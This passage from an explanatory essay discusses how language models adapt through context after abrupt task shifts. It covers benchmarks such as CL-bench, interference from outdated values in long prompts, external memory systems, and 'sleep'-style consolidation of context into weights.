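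More varied training widens the range, as it did for the transformers that learned to handle new Markov chains after training on enough of them. But the model also has to practice using the prompt in the right way during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with made-up words in *From Copying to Composition*. Each prompt assigns word endings to "big", "small", "one" and "many", shows three of the four combinations, and leaves the fourth for the model to fill in. In their example, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak, so the form for many big wugs is wug-or-nak. The prompt also gives zud-or-um for one big zud, and a model that copies this closest example answers wug-or-um.

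Of 17 models, six strongly favored the copied answer, eight strongly favored the correct one, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, followed the rule.

The researchers then trained small models further in several ways. Reading more text that contained definitions did not help. Penalizing the attention heads that favored copying stopped those heads from attending to the closest ending, but the models still could not produce the correct form. They learned to produce it from synthetic documents that defined endings and then required the models to supply them. Exercises made from rewritten real documents taught models to follow labels that a prompt had redefined, but did not improve performance on the word-ending task. Each kind of training improved only the use of context that it practiced.

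### Knowledge found only in the prompt

CL-bench, a test by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), measures whether language models can use knowledge that their training did not provide. Experts wrote 500 contexts, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the manual for a new product, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The experts invented the material, altered real material, or took it from obscure or very recent sources. *ContextGuard* (2026) notes that GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of 1,000 sampled tasks without the contexts.

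When given the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports newer scores from September, including 27.0% for Kimi-K3 and 27.6% for Hy4-preview. That comparison left out the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the best current score may be higher.

The scores understate how much the models take from the context, because an answer counts only if it meets every requirement, and a task has 16.6 requirements on average. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements would solve only 24% of such tasks. In one case, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery using a function that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative omitted a mandatory airspace request and left the drone and destination blank, so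 it met two of the four requirements.

Models' failures rarely came from missing information. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the items it examined to the task or its context, and 71.6% were stated outright, but twelve methods designed to help models use this information did little better than giving them the full context. Dou and colleagues found that more than half of each model's failures involved ignoring something in the context, and about 60% or more involved misusing it (a failure could count as both).

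Models did worst when they had to discover a rule for themselves. Their average success rate was 11.8% on tasks that required finding laws in data or reasoning within a simulated environment, about six points below the rest. These tasks are closer to an abrupt shift, where the new rule usually comes without an explanation. Models also struggle with everyday material. *CL-bench Life* (2026) includes tasks like finding the largest recurring waste of money in four months of bank statements, and Hy4-preview solved 21.5% of the benchmark's tasks.

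### Can reasoning build new procedures?

A model may not need training on a task if it has been trained on the operations the task requires. When it writes out its reasoning, it can apply one familiar operation to the result of another. Given two points on a line, for example, it can calculate the slope and then write down the formula, even if it was never trained to infer lines from examples. On this view, a long context provides working space in which a model with fixed weights can carry out a new procedure.

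CL-bench results modestly support this view. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 21.2% to 23.7%, with a gain of 5.9 points on tasks that use experimental data. GPT-5.2 gained little from extra effort, and its score fell on some kinds of task.

Training models to reason from documents helped more. *Learning to Learn from Context* rewrote 3,515 public documents, changing names and numbers so that a model could not answer from memory. It kept only questions that a teacher model answered well with the document and poorly without it. Fine-tuning a 35-billion-weight model on about 9,600 such examples, including the teacher's reasoning, raised its CL-bench score from 13.7% to 22.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 24.6%, slightly above the 23.9% scored by the far larger Qwen3.8-2.4T.

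The fine-tuned model's score also rose from 47.4% to 63.8% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, although reinforcement learning later undid most of this gain. Its scores on tests of factual knowledge barely changed. These results suggest that learning from context, which the model still acquired through slow weight updates, is partly a general skill that can extend well beyond the training tasks.

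### Old examples that stay in the prompt

After an abrupt shift, the prompt still contains examples of the old task. Suppose it contains 20 examples of 2x followed by examples of −2x, all with x = 1, and a network fits one slope to all of them, weighting them equally. The slope is 1.2 after five new examples and 0 after 20, and it comes within 0.1 of −2 only after 780. The one-weight network came that close after 17 examples of gradient descent, because each update erased part of the old rule. Adapting through context can therefore be slower than updating the weights, for the same reason that the two-source learner adapts slowly if it assumes no switch can occur.

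A transformer can learn to discount old examples, but it may not do so if its training never included a switch between functions. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear functions of two inputs and on functions of the squared inputs, with a single function per prompt. They then tested prompts with up to 20 examples of one type followed by up to 20 of the other. Predictions for the new quadratic function got worse as the number of preceding linear examples increased. Additional quadratic examples improved the predictions, but each one helped less than the one before.

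The speed of recovery also depended on the order of training. Networks recovered fastest when the second half of training had used only the type of function they now had to switch to, and slowest when each training step had used a randomly chosen type. The fast recovery may be partly due to a bias toward the type they trained on last, which would not help with a switch in the other direction.

Language models have similar trouble when a fact changes during a conversation. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models a series of values for the same variable and asked for the current one. Of 333 wrong answers from a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, 331 were earlier values of that variable. Larger models, including GPT-4o, handled more changes but still made mistakes when the prompt contained 64 old values. They answered every question correctly when the prompt was equally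 long but the value never changed.

The cause lies in how attention divides its weight. Each position gets a share that depends on its score, and the shares add up to 1. If the current value scores 2 points higher than each of k old values, its share among them is

e² / (e² + k)

The current value gets 88% of the attention with one old value in the context, 48% with eight, and 10% with 64. It still gets more attention than any single old value, but with eight or more, the old values together outweigh it. To keep a 90% share against 64 old values, the current value would need a score about 6.4 points higher than theirs.

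When a model answered with an old value, Guo and colleagues could still read the current one from its internal activity with a simple classifier, which gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Redirecting attention toward the current value corrected most of these errors without changing the weights, at least when the question asked for the value directly.

Newer models have largely solved the simple version. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 test questions correctly with 256 old values in the prompt. Histories in which each change depends on earlier ones are harder. With logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Nine of Opus's failures were due to the limit on output length. Both models were right every time when the prompt stated the final state.

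The word-ending test shows a related weakness, in which the misleading example is close to the question rather than old. Yang and colleagues blocked a model's attention to different parts of the prompt. In models that copied, blocking attention to the ending in the closest example changed the preference between the two answers most. In models that followed the rule, blocking attention to the word in the question that named the requested form had the larger effect.

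They also followed OLMo-2-7B through its training. Control shifted from the closest example to the requested word between 336 and 630 billion tokens. The model's choices became better than chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it began to produce the missing form by itself at about 3.6 trillion.

Labeling outdated information helps. When an old value appeared again near the question, the Qwen model returned an old value in more than 75% of cases, but in only 25.5% when the text described the repeated value as historical. Dropping old material can also help. Rød and colleagues describe an earlier test by Coleman and others in which a 13-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 100% with one short story in its prompt to about 75% with eight. Summarizing the earlier stories did not prevent the decline, but keeping only the most recent ones stabilized performance.

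If the network in the slope example used a fixed window of the last ten examples, it would reach −2 after ten new ones, no matter how long the old task had lasted. But every estimate would rest on only ten examples, which would make it sensitive to noise. A fixed window also brings back a form of forgetting, because if 2x returned, the network would have to infer it again.

### Long contexts and what they cost

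A language model's performance often declines before its context window is full. Every model that Dou and colleagues examined by input length solved fewer CL-bench tasks as inputs grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5's performance fell the most, by more than 20% between inputs under 15,000 tokens and inputs over 120,000.

Length affects some uses of context more than others. *LEAPS* (2026) reports that models perform fairly consistently across context lengths on many recall tests, but that their performance falls significantly with length on its own tests of changing state. One reason may be that transformers do not update a record of the state after each event. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) cites evidence that models instead gather the relevant facts when the question arrives. Similarly, a system that stores a bank account's transactions but not its balance has to add them all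 up whenever someone asks for the balance.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests models on sequences with up to 64,000 changes of state. It concludes that understanding many tasks involving real source code requires more state tracking than current language models can do.

How well a model adapts through context also depends on how the examples are arranged in the prompt. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, presented several tasks one after another in the same prompt. Some models retained an earlier task best when its examples were spaced moderately far apart. People benefit from spaced practice in a similar way, but spacing only helps a model while all the examples fit in its context window.

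Reprocessing a long context also takes a lot of computation. Suppose an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, takes 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each one. It produces or collects 100,000 tokens, but if it reprocesses the whole history at every step, it processes about 5 million. Systems avoid much of this work by storing the results of attention for text that has not changed. But deleting a passage in the middle normally makes the stored results for everything after it unusable.

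Letting a model edit its own context can limit both interference and computation. Usually, the software around a model summarizes the history when the window fills up. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) compared this with letting the model decide when to condense its history and what to keep. With a budget of 32,000 tokens on a document research test, GPT 6.1's score rose from 21% to 56%. Kimi also improved while processing up to 41% fewer input tokens. Models differed widely in how often and how early they condensed their history, and changes to the instructions shifted the timing. Reusing stored results for text that an edit left unchanged reduced input-processing computation by up to 15% per request, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

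*Context Language Models* (2026) treats the context as a file that the model can rewrite freely. Without further training, existing models that worked this way were 11.4% more accurate than the best other methods on the BrowseComp-Plus research test and used 21.5% less computation. Refining the written instructions for managing the file raised accuracy on another task by up to 35.9 points.

These results are the best support for the word "small" in the fourth premise. A smaller context helped because it left less irrelevant text to interfere with the answer and less text to process, not because fewer numbers can change faster. The model also has to judge what it will need later, and after an abrupt shift it may already have deleted the evidence that would show that an earlier task has returned.

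### After the context is gone

A model loses what it learned from context when that context is gone, unless something stores it. The simplest store is external memory, such as notes or a database, from which the system copies relevant entries into later prompts. Adaptation stays fast because a new note can affect the next answer, and the weights don't change.

A memory that only accumulates notes has the same problem with outdated evidence as a long prompt. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) takes a different approach with StateMem, which keeps an explicit record of the current state. The paper reports that on a benchmark of changing facts, StateMem scored 0.363 out of 1 with a DeepSeek model, while the same model scored 0.149 with the whole transcript in its prompt. With a smaller Qwen model, the scores were 0.233 and 0.149, and another memory system did almost as well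 as StateMem.

The paper introduced both the method and the benchmark, which includes traps meant to defeat a model that simply holds the transcript, so the advantage may not be as large in ordinary use. But on LongMemEval, an existing test, a model using StateMem also answered questions about time better than one given the full transcript (0.624 against 0.391). On simple recall it came within a few points of the full transcript while reading far less text. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* argues that an explicit state works better than a long context past some length that depends on the model.

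External memory can give a frozen model a new rule, but the weights must already contain the skills to apply it. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) adds that stores of separate items either grow without limit or lose information through compression. If the memory is itself a neural network that keeps learning, that network is subject to catastrophic forgetting.

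One proposal combines a core model with a working memory for the current interaction and a long-term memory for facts and experiences. The system would adapt immediately by retrieving memories into its context. Occasionally, once it had gathered enough experience, it would replay those memories to train the core model, a process called consolidation. The proposal resembles the theory of complementary learning systems, but it includes no experiments, and its value depends on whether consolidation can work without damaging the core model.

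### Moving knowledge from context into weights

Google researchers have built a version of consolidation that they call sleep. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, use a network whose feedforward blocks update at different rates. Faster blocks take in recent information, and slower ones keep it longer. Before a fast block changes, the model copies what that block contributes into the next slower one:

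1. The system calculates the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a small, low-rank set of weights to the slower block. It trains only these, so that the model with the new fast weights behaves like the model before the change.
3. It applies the fast block's update and clears the small additions that the block had collected from earlier sleeps.

If the fast block updates ten times as often as the slower one, ten such transfers happen before the slower block changes. In a second phase, called dreaming, the model writes synthetic training examples and is rewarded, through reinforcement learning, for those that improve its performance after fine-tuning.

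The researchers tested the first phase alone on three text classification datasets in which new categories arrived over time. The network with sleep was more accurate than both a network that relied on context without sleep and one trained with elastic weight consolidation. On tests with long documents, more stages of consolidation improved the results. The researchers also describe a trade-off in which memory that updates less often lasts longer but adapts less.

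*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) describes a lighter form of sleep, in which a model stores recent context in fast weights before clearing it. It repeats part of its computation several times to refine these weights, then continues at normal speed. On synthetic tasks, longer sleep made models better at using text they had cleared. The paper examines whether the same mechanism can help models trained on web text to learn from fewer examples.

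Consolidation is slow because it relies on weight updates, but it need not delay adaptation. A model can follow a new rule from its context within a few examples while thousands of training steps store the rule in its weights in the background. The delay matters only if the context runs out before the rule is stored. Consolidation still requires the extra computation, and protecting old knowledge can still make new knowledge slower to store, as it did for SDFT in the eight-method comparison.

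Forgetting comes back whenever consolidation changes weights that other knowledge uses. Behrouz and colleagues avoid this during the transfer by freezing the old weights and training new ones, but the new weights take up space. If each sleep adds weights of rank 8 to a layer that is 4,096 units wide, it adds 65,536 weights, and 1,000 sleeps add about 66 million, nearly half as many as a standard feedforward layer of that width contains. The additions accumulate in the slowest block because it has no slower block to pass them to. The researchers suggest reserving the weights in advance and activating them when needed, which limits how many sleeps the model can go through.

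The other steps are less protected. The transfer reproduces the old behavior only approximately, the fast block's own weights still change, and the paper says that repeated self-improvement can cause catastrophic forgetting. Google Research's October 2026 announcement, *The sleep framework*, describes the method as mitigating forgetting, not eliminating it.

After an abrupt shift, developers must also decide when to consolidate what a model has learned in context into its weights. Training a model to imitate its own behavior copies its mistakes, so consolidating while it still answers with outdated values from its context makes those answers last. Consolidating a new rule too early is also risky, because the rule may be temporary. Suppose a hospital trained a new relation between fever and sepsis into its model's weights during the first weeks of a pandemic. If the old mix of patients returned,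 the model would have to unlearn that relation, whereas a note in its prompt could be deleted.
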